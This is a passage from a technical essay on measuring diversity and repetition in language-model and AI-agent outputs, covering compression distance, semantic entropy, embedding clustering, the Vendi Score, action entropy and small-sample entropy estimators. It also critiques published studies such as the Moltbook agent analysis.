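After 500 rounds, the sessions contained an average of 3,572 different words, compared with an expected 3,382. In the last 200 of 1,000 rounds, new words appeared at twice the expected rate (0.70 per 100 tokens, compared with 0.35).

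Part of that late excess may come from the baseline. The formula draws words with replacement, so a word that occurs once in the whole session has only about an 8% chance of first appearing in the final fifth, compared with 20% if the session's actual words were randomly reordered. Random reordering would be a fairer baseline, and its curve would end at the observed total.

### Compression distance

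A compression program saves space by replacing repeated strings with short references to earlier ones, so two similar texts take less space together than apart. Normalised compression distance (NCD) uses this saving to compare them. *The Google Similarity Distance* gives the formula as

$$\text{NCD} = \frac{C(xy)-C_{\text{small}}}{C_{\text{large}}}$$

where C(xy) is the compressed length of the two texts joined together, and C_small and C_large are the smaller and larger of their separate compressed lengths. Identical texts should score close to 0 and unrelated ones close to 1. To measure a model's variety, an analyst averages the distance over many pairs of its replies. The method has the advantage of picking up repeated strings of different lengths without a choice of n.

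The result depends on the compressor. Identical texts score exactly 0 only if the second copy adds nothing to the compressed length, which is one of the conditions that *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity* (2015) lists for a "normal" compressor. In practice, the score can be much higher. *Information Distance* (2012) reports that comparing each DNA sequence with itself gave distances between 0.002 and 0.006 with the program PPMZ, but between 0.5 and 1 with gzip. Gzip worked well on books, but it finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, so an analyst who compresses a long session as one file will miss repetition between distant parts.

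Short texts cause a different problem. Suppose the compressor adds h bytes of overhead to every file, and two unrelated replies each need a further a bytes. Then C_small and C_large are both h + a, C(xy) is h + 2a, and the distance is

$$\text{NCD} = \frac{a}{h+a}$$

With 20 bytes of overhead, two unrelated replies score 0.98 if each needs 1,000 bytes but only 0.83 if each needs 100. Short replies also contain few repeated strings long enough to save space, so a paraphrase can score about the same as an unrelated text. The table of invented replies omits compression distance because each reply has only six words, so the scores would mostly reflect overhead.

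### The Moltbook study

The best-known use of these measures under the name "behavioral entropy" is in *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network where all the participants are AI agents. The study analysed about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in January and February 2026. Its "agent behavioral entropy" consists of the word entropy of all of an agent's comments, pooled, and Self-NCD, the average compression distance between 30 random pairs of those comments.

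The analysis covered the 8,452 agents with ten or more comments, and the plot showed 5,000 of them. The median word entropy was 8.36 bits, an effective number of about 330 words, and the median Self-NCD was 0.833. The 67.5% of agents with a Self-NCD of at least 0.8 were judged to be varied. Another 29.0% scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and 3.6% scored lower, including 1.7% that scored below 0.3 and typically posted fixed promotional messages.

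The agents' varied wording did not mean that they were responding to one another. For about 50,000 comments, Shekkizhar and Earle measured how much vocabulary each comment shared with the post above it, ignoring common function words, and subtracted its average overlap with ten random posts. They report that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post. In the sample, 56% shared no content words with their post. A comparison of embeddings found meaningful relevance in only 29% of the comments with no shared words, so different wording for the same topic explains only some of the lack of overlap.

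Later comments on a post also added less new information. On average, 82% of the words in a post's second comment had not appeared in the first. The share of new words fell to 32% by the fifteenth comment and 10% by the thirtieth. An agent can therefore vary its comments from post to post while adding little to any one discussion.

The compression result is the weakest part of the study. Shekkizhar and Earle rejected compression distance as a measure of relevance because the median comment had only 22 tokens, so overhead would dominate and give nearly identical values whatever the topic. Yet Self-NCD uses compression distance to compare pairs of the same short comments. In the calculation above, two unrelated texts of 100 compressed bytes each scored 0.83, about the same as the study's median. Those byte counts are only illustrative, and the study's definition does not specify a compressor.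 But with 20 bytes of overhead, two unrelated comments would need at least 80 bytes each to reach the 0.8 cut-off, so the cut-off may partly separate agents that write long comments from those that write short ones.

Short comments that make the same point in different words could also score as varied. The lowest scores are more trustworthy, because only near-copies are likely to compress that well. A useful control would be to calculate the distance between comments of the same lengths by different agents. If that were also about 0.83, the typical agent's comments would, by this measure, differ from each other as much as comments by different agents do.

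The word entropy figures depend partly on how much text each agent wrote. Ten comments of 22 tokens contain 220 tokens, so their entropy can't exceed log₂ 220, or 7.8 bits. An agent with that little text would fall below the median of 8.36 even if it never repeated a word. Some agents in the study had thousands of comments and could therefore score higher. Measuring entropy on the same number of tokens from every agent would remove this advantage.

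The decay of new information also needs a baseline, because the store of earlier words grows with every comment. Under Heaps' law, if all comments are equally long, the proportion of new words in the k-th comment is roughly k^β − (k−1)^β. With β at 0.6, it would fall from 52% in the second comment to 21% in the fifteenth and 15% in the thirtieth, even if nobody became more repetitive. The Moltbook curve starts higher and ends lower, so this law alone does not reproduce it. However, fewer than 5% of posts had as many as 30 comments, so the last values describe only the longest threads. Some of those threads may contain many comments by one agent, since one agent commented 1,002 times on a single post. Repeating the calculation on artificial threads, assembled from comments on different posts, would show how much of the decay comes from accumulating text.

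The study also pools each agent's comments regardless of order, so its entropy figures measure how varied the comments were over the three weeks but can't show whether they became less varied during that time.

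## Measuring variety in meaning, conversational moves and actions

Word counts treat "Switch the router off and on" as new text, even when the assistant has already suggested restarting the router four times. To count it as a repeat, an analyst has to group replies by what they mean or do. The analyst can group them using a test of logical implication, embeddings or a judge model, and these methods can give very different entropies for the same session.

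### Grouping replies that imply each other

The best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy, which was developed to detect unreliable answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. A small language model trained to recognise entailment checks both directions. Its input includes the question with each answer, because an answer such as "Paris" is not a claim on its own.

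Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counted as three separate answers, they have an entropy of 0.94 nats. Merging the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the effective number of answers falls from 2.6 to 1.4.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the measure to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored shared meanings. High entropy is the warning sign in that setting, whereas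 low entropy is the concern when looking for diversity collapse. Low entropy is still desirable when a user asks the same factual question twice.

The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a discrete version, which uses only the share of sampled answers in each group and performed about as well. The discrete version can be calculated from the text alone, so it is a behavioural entropy.

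Mutual entailment suits short factual answers better than advice. "Unplug it for about ten seconds" implies a restart, but "Restart the router" does not imply ten seconds, so a strict test would count them as different in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues report a similar failure, where their method separated answers that gave a launch date of 1 October 1998 from those that gave only the year. Long replies are even harder to compare, because two may agree on some points and differ on others. For biographies, the same researchers split each text into single claims and tested the claims one by one. An analyst can do the same with a reply that contains three suggestions.

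The entailment models also make mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found their model 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small entailment model and found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. Failing to merge answers with the same meaning can be a more common error. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. The entailment models gave them a mean similarity of only 0.29. If a model's replies become more uniform in length during a session, such a test could merge more of them, and measured variety would fall even though only their length had changed.

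### Clustering embeddings

Entailment tests compare replies in pairs, and a session of 500 replies has 124,750 pairs. An embedding model only needs to process each reply once. The analyst then groups two replies together if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The choice of threshold has a large effect on the result.

Suppose an embedding model gives these similarities for the router exchange (the values are invented). The two restart replies that differ by one word score 0.97 with each other, and each scores 0.85 with "Switch the router off and on". "Unplug it for about ten seconds" scores between 0.65 and 0.70 with the other restart replies. The advice to move closer and check the password scores 0.45 with every other reply. Two replies share a group if a chain of similarities above the threshold connects them.

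| Threshold | Groups among all eight replies | Entropy of replies 1–4 (bits) | Entropy of replies 5–8 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The session's measured variety rises at a threshold of 0.90 but falls to zero at 0.60. An analyst who tries several thresholds and reports only one can choose the finding, so it is better to fix the threshold in advance and also report results for nearby thresholds.

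Human judgement is the best guide to choosing the similarity threshold. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) used 0.75, which native speakers' evaluations had supported. *HEDGE* (2025), which detects false answers about images, tuned the threshold automatically to separate true answers from false ones. A study of diversity usually can't do this, because it has no true and false answers to tune against. A threshold also applies only to one embedding model, because another may give the same pair of texts a quite different similarity.

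Some clustering methods fix the number of groups instead. If the analyst asks for four groups in every window, replies 5–8 will score 2 bits, because each of the four wordings gets its own group. The analyst can avoid this by clustering all the replies in a study together, then counting how many of each window's replies fall into each shared group. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) forms its groups based on how closely answers surround a central example and how far apart the groups are. Groups that are well separated in embedding space may still not be the ones a user would care about.

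### Labels from a judge model

A judge model can apply any definition of "the same" that the analyst writes down. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a judge model is prompted to decide whether a second response would give the reader substantially new information. The paper also reports a classifier trained for mathematical solutions, which was 89% accurate on 200 held-out examples. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes NoveltyBench, a benchmark that treats two responses as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from the other. Its classifier was trained on 1,000 of 1,100 hand-labelled pairs. NoveltyBench counts the groups of equivalent responses, regardless of their sizes.

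Pairwise judgements can contradict one another. A judge may match reply A with B and B with C but find A and C different. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) handles this by putting all connected replies in one group, but a single reply can then merge groups with different meanings. For example, "Restart the router and move closer" might match both replies that advise restarting the router and replies that advise moving closer.

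A fixed list of labels works better than pairwise comparison for conversational moves. In every session, the judge assigns each reply to one of the same categories, such as advice, question, agreement or summary. Researchers have labelled empathy tactics in supportive chats this way. The analyst still needs a rule for replies that contain several moves, because labelling only the main move, labelling every sentence and treating each combination as its own category will give different entropies.

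How finely to group answers depends on the purpose. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical answers, lets its judge group two answers together if they recommend the same class of drug, which could be too coarse for a pharmacist. The paper calls such clustering "inherently underdetermined", since several groupings may be reasonable. Its check consisted of inspecting 50 groups by hand. Looking within each group reveals answers that were wrongly merged, but not separate groups that should have been one.

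Labelling errors also make uniform replies look varied. If a model gives the same kind of advice in every reply and the judge puts one reply in ten into the same wrong category, the measured entropy is 0.47 bits instead of zero.

### The Vendi Score

All these methods force replies into groups, so a pair just above the threshold counts as identical and a pair just below it as entirely different. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid the cut-off by computing an effective number directly from the similarities. For n replies, the analyst fills an n × n matrix K with the similarity of every pair, with 1 for each reply compared with itself, and divides it by n. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of K/n add up to 1 and, for a valid similarity function such as the cosine similarity of embeddings, are never negative. They can therefore take the place of the proportions in Shannon's formula:

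$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector without changing its direction. If m of the n replies are identical and have similarity 0 with the rest, they form a block of ones in K. Each row of that block adds up to m/n in K/n, so a vector with ones in those positions and zeros elsewhere is scaled by m/n, which is the group's share of the replies. When all the replies fall into such groups, the Vendi Score therefore equals the effective number calculated from the groups' shares.

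For two replies with similarity s, the matrix is

$$\frac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac{s}{2} \\ \tfrac{s}{2} & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \frac{1+s}{2}, \quad \lambda_2 = \frac{1-s}{2}$$

With s = 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. With s = 0.9, they are 0.95 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.199 nats, and the two replies count as about 1.22 items. With s = 1, the score is 1.

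The score can be much lower than the number of distinct ideas. In the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, different ideas in response to one prompt had a median similarity of about 0.7. If ten replies offer ten different ideas and every pair has a similarity of 0.7, one eigenvalue is 0.73, the other nine are 0.03 each, and the score is 3.2. Interpreting the score therefore requires a reference value, calculated with the same embedding model from replies that people agree are varied.

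The Vendi Score cannot exceed the number of replies, so windows should contain equal numbers of replies, or the analyst should divide the score by the number of replies, as Kong and colleagues did for each ten-round interval of their simulations. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers. All versions ignore the order of the replies. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score highly, so someone has to check that the varied replies make sense.

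### Mean distance and intrinsic dimension

Mean cosine distance is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of replies. It is easy to compute, but different sets can share the same value. Suppose a model gives two unrelated replies twice each. Two of the six pairs are identical and four have similarity 0, so the mean distance is 0.67. Four replies in which every pair has a similarity of 1/3 also have a mean distance of 0.67. The Vendi Score is 2 for the first set and 3.5 for the second. In Friedman and Dieng's comparison of models that generate molecules, one model ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi Score, because its molecules differed on average but included many duplicates.

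Differences in average similarity are also hard to interpret. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that average similarity fell by 0.2 from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which shows little more than that diversity increased. The paper's method instead splits responses into claims and groups equivalent ones to calculate an effective number of claims.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on datasets in which they varied the number of categories, the evenness of their sizes or the distance between them. For Wikipedia sentences, they checked whether each measure ranked five datasets correctly. The correlation with the correct ranking, averaged over the three kinds of change, was 0.88 for Graph Entropy, which is computed from a network linking the embeddings, and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. Mean pairwise distance did worse on all three kinds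 of change, and they advise against it. It was weak at detecting changes in the number and evenness of categories with one embedding model and reasonable with another. These datasets each had 10,000 sentences, so a different measure may work better on a window of ten replies.

Intrinsic dimension describes something else: the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. Points along a curve have dimension 1 even if the curve winds through a space of 384 dimensions. The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) estimates the dimension d from the ratio μ between each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour and its distance to its nearest. Where points are spread evenly at that scale,

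$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

so the median ratio is 2^(1/d). On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest, but in ten dimensions it is only 7% farther.

Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, applied TwoNN to 7,500 simulated discussions. In groups of two, three or five, each model wrote a short thematic label for an online comment, revised it over one to five rounds, and then gave a final version. Across the pooled labels of all the models, intrinsic dimension fell from 7.66 to 0.42 in groups of five and from 7.94 to 0.64 in groups of three, but barely changed in groups of two, from 13.55 to 13.11. Average cosine similarity rose only slightly. The researchers concluded that cosine similarity captures alignment in wording, while intrinsic dimension reflects a deeper compression of meaning.

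Near-copies are a simpler explanation for much of the contrast. A dimension of 0.42 can't be a number of directions, since even a line has dimension 1. By the formula above, the fall from 7.66 to 0.42 means that the second-nearest neighbour went from about 9% farther away than the nearest to about five times as far. Models that agree on a label for the same comment will write near-copies, which can produce such ratios. Exact copies are a further problem because the distance between them is zero, so the result depends on how the software treats them.

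Mean similarity hardly changes with this kind of agreement. When five models each label 500 comments, each label shares its comment with only 4 of the other 2,499. If the average included all pairs of labels, the models could agree perfectly on every comment without changing it much. The two measures may have diverged because TwoNN depends on close neighbours, while the average includes every pair.

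The transcripts show a loss of meaning in some cases. In one discussion, the models started with labels including "Criticizing Enabling Culture" and "Misguided Compassion", and all five later adopted "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". In another, the models settled on a label that kept the meaning of their first attempts. Annotators often discuss their labels to reach agreement, so a fall in variety is partly the purpose of the task.

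### Actions, tools and trajectories

An agent's log already contains categories, since each entry records an action such as searching, reading a file or running code. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) applies Shannon's formula to these logs in three ways. Action entropy is the entropy of the types of action, and tool entropy is the entropy of the tools the agent calls. Trajectory entropy is the entropy of whole runs, so "search, read, answer" and "search, code, test, answer" count as two categories.

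The framework's main test used 72 synthetic runs, in which four scripted agent patterns each performed six tasks three times.

| Scripted pattern | Action entropy (bits) | Tool entropy (bits) | Trajectory entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches, then answers | 1.78 | 0 | 1.53 |
| Searches and runs code | 2.25 | 0.72 | 1.89 |
| Plans, then executes | 2.80 | 0.81 | 1.80 |

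This test shows only that the software computes the formulas sensibly on logs whose structure was known in advance. For example, the direct pattern always takes the same two steps, so its action entropy must be 1 bit and its trajectory entropy must be zero. The test gives no evidence about how real agents behave, and none of the patterns was a long session in which an agent gradually got stuck.

Arigbabu also ran a real agent that plans courses of study, three times in each of two software frameworks. The entropies were the same in both frameworks, at 2.32 bits for actions, 2 bits for tools and zero for trajectories. Both frameworks had recorded their work as the same five planning steps, which gives an action entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Arigbabu acknowledges that the match comes from the recording format and is not evidence that the two systems behave identically.

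An analyst applying these measures to a long session must choose how much detail to record about each action. If an agent reissues a failed command with a different file name each time, recording only "run command" gives an entropy of zero, while recording the full text makes every attempt look new. A workable compromise is to record the command and its purpose, with placeholders for names and numbers. Trajectory entropy also requires several trajectories, because a single one always scores zero. The analyst can split a session into episodes, for example one per user request, and treat each as a trajectory.

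### Loops that a simple count misses

Suppose an agent alternates between two actions, A and B, in the sequence ABABAB. Its entropy is 1 bit per turn, the same as for a random sequence with equal shares. Conditional entropy tells the two apart, and here the history can be just the previous turn:

$$H(Y_t \mid Y_{t-1}) = -\sum_a p(a) \sum_b p(b \mid a) \log_2 p(b \mid a)$$

Here p(b | a) is the proportion of turns following action a that fall in category b. In the loop, B always follows A and A always follows B, so every term is zero and the conditional entropy is zero. For the random sequence it stays at 1 bit. Counting which action follows which therefore reveals a two-turn loop that a simple count of actions misses. Detecting longer loops may require conditioning on more than one previous turn. With many categories and few turns, though, most sequences of previous turns occur only once,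 and the conditional entropy drops towards zero even when there is no loop.

Models can fall into two-turn loops. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. They measured this similarity as 1 minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart (the number of character changes needed, scaled from 0 to 1). It was 0.60 for Llama3-70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. The pattern persisted when they switched randomly among four prompts or alternated among four models.

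The experiment may exaggerate the loops slightly, because it kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round. The task also required the meaning to stay the same, so only the wording could vary. A model that repeats one sentence forever would also score 1 on this measure. Comparing each reply with each of the previous two distinguishes repetition from alternation, because an alternating model's reply is more similar to the one two rounds earlier than to the one just before it.

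An agent that alternates between editing a file and running the tests also scores as a loop, so the analyst should check whether the edits differ before calling the pattern a collapse.

### Facts that embeddings miss, and how to check

Embeddings place texts about the same subject close together, even when they contradict each other. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, for example by replacing Paris with Madrid. Across 1,000 pairs, the original and altered answers had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. Two replies that similar have a Vendi Score of 1.20, so an assistant that tries a new diagnosis each time in the same sentence structure would look almost completely repetitive. Hoche and colleagues also trained an encoder that reads the question with the answer, and it improved results in 120 of 126 tests of uncertainty estimation. Those tests used factual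 questions, so the encoder's value for open-ended sessions is unknown.

Comparing one automatic measure with another doesn't show which is right. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) used semantic entropy to measure diversity and found that its correlation with other diversity scores varied. The paper attributes this to semantic entropy measuring ideas while the other scores mainly measure wording. That is plausible, but errors in grouping responses by meaning could produce the same pattern, so human labels are needed to tell the two explanations apart.

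Su and colleagues note that human ratings of a whole set's diversity are costly, feasible only for small sets, and can be influenced by the quality of the writing. It is easier to show someone two replies with the prompt and ask whether the replies give the same advice or make the same move. The sample should include pairs that the method merged and pairs that it kept apart, with extra pairs near the threshold. It should also cover both early and late turns, because a method that makes more wrong merges late in a session will show a decline in diversity even if there is none. Two people should label the same pairs, since a method can't be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

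Labellers should not know which turn or model a reply came from, or they may find the repetition they expect. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) used simple blinding to study novelty. A computer science professor spent about five hours comparing 30 pairs of research ideas, one human and one generated, with the sources hidden and the order shuffled. The professor preferred the human idea every time. With no exceptions in 30 pairs, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 10%, so a study that depends on small changes in entropy needs a few hundred pairs.

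## Estimating entropy from few and dependent responses

Having too few responses is a problem even when every label is correct. A ten-turn window holds only ten responses, so a model with twenty different behaviours can't show them all. The simplest estimate of entropy, called the plug-in estimate, applies Shannon's formula directly to the observed frequencies and is too low on average.

### Why small samples look repetitive

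Suppose a model picks at random among 20 equally likely behaviours. Its true entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Ten responses can show at most ten behaviours, so the plug-in estimate can never exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. It is usually well below that, because some behaviours repeat by chance. It averages 2.91 bits, which corresponds to an effective number of about 7.5 behaviours instead of 20.

The bias remains even when the sample is large enough to include every category. If a model has two equally likely moves and the analyst sees two responses, they match half the time, giving an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, giving 1 bit. The estimate averages 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) give the general proof in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. The observed frequencies are correct on average, but entropy is a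 concave function of them, so the average estimate can't exceed the true entropy.

For K possible categories and n independent responses, the estimated entropy falls short of the true entropy by roughly (K − 1)/(2n) nats. The shortfall therefore depends on both how varied the model's responses are and the sample size.

| Responses in the window | 20 equal behaviours (true value 4.32) | 8 equal behaviours (true value 3.00) | 2 equal behaviours (true value 1.00) |
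|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91 | 2.39 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 3.52 | 2.72 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 4.01 | 2.90 | 0.99 |

*Average plug-in entropy in bits, for independent responses.*

Small-sample bias can hide a collapse. If a model goes from 20 equally likely behaviours to 2, its entropy falls by 3.32 bits, but estimates from ten-response windows fall by only about 2 bits. The bias can also make an unchanged model appear to collapse. If an analyst compares 50 early responses with 10 late ones from a model that uses all 20 behaviours equally often throughout, the estimated entropy drops from about 4.0 bits to 2.9.

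The Miller-Madow correction adds the approximate shortfall back:

$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H_{\text{plug-in}} + \frac{m-1}{2n} \quad \text{(in nats)}$$

Here m is the number of categories observed. If ten responses fall into eight categories, the correction is 7/20 = 0.35 nats, or about 0.50 bits. If six of those categories appear once and two appear twice, the plug-in estimate is 2.92 bits and the corrected estimate is 3.43 bits. This is still far below 4.32 bits because the formula does not account for the twelve behaviours that never appeared.

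Arora and colleagues write the correction with K, the number of possible categories, in place of m. With K = 20, it adds 1.37 bits and raises the estimate to 4.29 bits. But it would add the same amount to a window in which the model gave one response ten times, so the estimate would be 1.37 bits even though the responses did not vary.

The correction works best when responses far outnumber categories. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, warns that "bias-corrected" estimates are probably still biased outside this range. Standard confidence intervals also drastically understate the error there, so a narrow interval around an entropy estimate from ten turns is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

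### Allowing for behaviours that never appeared

The Chao-Shen estimator uses categories seen exactly once, called singletons, to judge how much the sample has missed. If f₁ of the n responses are singletons, it estimates that the observed categories account for a share Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n of the model's behaviour. It multiplies each observed proportion p̂ᵢ by Ĉ, which leaves room for unseen categories. Then it divides each entropy term by the probability that such a category would show up at least once in n responses, so that rare categories also stand in for those the sample missed:

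$$\hat H_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \log_2(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

In the sample with six singletons and two pairs, Ĉ is 0.4. Each singleton's proportion shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04 and contributes 0.55 bits, and each pair's shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08 and contributes 0.52 bits. The total is 4.36 bits, close to the true entropy.

Other samples from the same model give worse estimates. If all ten responses differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. Arora and colleagues avoid this by setting f₁ to n − 1, which gives 6.95 bits, or an effective number of about 123. For this model, about one window in fifteen would contain ten different responses.

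Grouping errors can also easily create false singletons, which inflate the entropy estimate. Suppose a model gives the same advice ten times, but the judge wrongly puts two of the paraphrases in categories of their own. The plug-in estimate is then 0.92 bits and the Chao-Shen estimate is 1.44, although the true value is zero. Microbiologists face the same problem when sequencing errors look like rare species. Chiu and Chao, in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, replace the observed singleton count with an estimate of the true count. For model responses, it is simpler to have someone read the singletons.

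Bayesian estimators start from an assumption about which distributions are plausible and update it with the data. The Wolpert-Wolf estimator in effect adds α imaginary responses to every category before averaging over the possible entropies. The choice of α can dominate the result. For the same ten responses and 20 possible categories, the estimator gives 2.5 bits with α = 0.01, 3.8 with α = 1 and 4.3 with α = 10.

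The Nemenman-Shafee-Bialek (NSB) estimator reduces this dependence by averaging over many values of α, weighted so that all entropies are about equally likely before any data are seen. Like Wolpert-Wolf, it requires the number of possible categories, so it suits a fixed list of conversational moves much better than open-ended ideas, since nobody knows how many different ideas the model could have offered.

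No estimator is best in every case. Arora and colleagues treated word frequencies from large collections of text in five languages as the true distributions, drew samples from them and compared the estimates. With 10,000 words, NSB had the smallest error in all five languages. With 100 words, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which is Chao-Shen without the coverage adjustment, was best in four of the five. However, it tended to overestimate entropy as samples grew.

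Their simulations with ten observations are closer in size to a session window. In these, Miller-Madow had the smallest error with 5 categories, the jackknife with 10, and Chao-Shen with 100 or 1,000. The jackknife estimates the bias by leaving out one observation at a time. Miller-Madow is therefore a reasonable choice for a handful of fixed labels, and Chao-Shen for open-ended clusters. Analysts should also report the plug-in values, because a decline that appears under only one estimator may be an artifact of that estimator.

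Bias especially distorts estimates of the mutual information between history and response. Each history has far fewer responses than the pool, so the plug-in estimate falls further below the true entropy for individual histories. If ten sessions all choose at random among the same ten phrases, the history makes no difference. With ten continuations per session, the plug-in estimate is about 3.26 bits for the pool but averages 2.55 within sessions. The analyst would report the difference, about 0.70 bits, as the influence of history, although the true value is zero.

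This problem has affected published results. Arora and colleagues repeated a study of whether a noun's grammatical gender is associated with the adjectives that describe it. Replacing the plug-in estimate with NSB cut the normalised mutual information from 20.0% to 11.4% in Italian and from 20.5% to 10.5% in Spanish. The association was smaller but remained significant in five of the seven languages.

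### Equal coverage, and the Copenhagen study

When the aim is to compare two models or windows, it can be enough to make their samples comparable without estimating either true entropy. The usual method is rarefaction, which means discarding responses at random until the samples match. Matching them on size seems natural, but Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, argue for matching them on coverage, the share of the whole population that belongs to categories already seen. One minus coverage is the chance that the next response will be of a new kind. Their estimate uses the singletons f₁ and the categories seen exactly twice, f₂:

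$$\hat C = 1-\frac{(n-1)\,f_1^{2}}{n\,\bigl(2f_2+(n-1)\,f_1\bigr)}$$

Their beetle data show how much the choice between equal sample size and equal coverage matters. A second-growth site yielded 140 species among 976 beetles, with 70 singletons and 17 pairs, for an estimated coverage of 93%. An old-growth site yielded 112 species among 237 beetles, with 84 singletons and 10 pairs, for an estimated coverage of 65%. Cutting the larger sample to 237 beetles leaves about 70 species, so the old-growth site looks 1.6 times as rich. Cutting it to 65% coverage leaves about 55 beetles and 31 species, which raises the ratio to 3.6. Equal sample sizes understate the difference because 237 beetles are enough to cover most of the community at the less varied site.

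*What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led by researchers at the University of Copenhagen, uses the same method in one of the largest measurements of diversity in language models. It covers 27 models and 155 topics. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests about every topic, once from its training alone and once with passages from web pages in its prompt. The 1.7 million answers contained about 70 million claims. After grouping equivalent claims, the researchers estimated the coverage of every sample on a topic, discarded claims at random until all the models' coverage matched the lowest, and computed the effective number of claims.

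Variety rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, more than five times as many as GPT-4o. In a statistical model of all the results, giving models web passages added about 656 effective claims to a baseline of 940. Small models produced about 219 more than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 fewer.

The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110 effective claims, 18.7% more than GPT-5. The search samples had such low coverage that the researchers thinned them only when they exceeded the lowest coverage among the models, so the true gap is probably larger. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7% less varied information than Google, but the shortfall is 15.7% by the paper's averages.

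I find the comparisons between models more convincing than the absolute numbers. A check of the grouping suggested that about 14% of the unclustered claims belonged in an existing group, and these false singletons lower the estimated coverage. The comparisons would still hold if the error rate is similar for every model. More importantly for long sessions, the study measures how many different claims a model makes across 200 separate conversations, so it doesn't show whether the model would keep making new ones over 200 turns of the same conversation.

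Comparing windows at equal coverage also has limits when samples are tiny. A window of ten different responses has an estimated coverage of zero, so it can't be compared with other windows this way. One window with low coverage can also force the analyst to discard most of the data from the others. Chao and Jost suggest collecting responses until coverage reaches a target, which is practical when the experimenter can draw more continuations from a saved history. In an ordinary session, the next response comes from the next turn, when the model's behaviour may already have changed.

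### Successive turns carry less information

The formulas so far treat responses as independent draws. In a session, a model that has just given advice may be more likely to give advice again, so each turn partly repeats what the analyst knew from the last one. De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral (2023), in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences*, tested ten estimators on sequences in which each item depends on the one before. For these, the approximate bias of the plug-in estimate has a second term:

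$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{m-1}{2n}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{m}\frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_i}$$

The λs are the eigenvalues, other than 1, of the matrix that gives the probability of each next category given the current one. With two equally common moves, the only such eigenvalue is 2r − 1, where r is the probability that the model repeats its last move.

If r is 0.9, λ is 0.8 and λ/(1 − λ) is 4. Over 100 turns, the first term is 0.005 nats and the second is 0.04. Miller-Madow corrects only the first, so it removes a ninth of the bias. Dependence between turns also makes estimates of how common each move is less precise. For that purpose, n turns are equivalent to about n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) independent ones, or roughly 11 when n is 100. A confidence interval that treats the 100 turns as independent will be about a third of its proper width.

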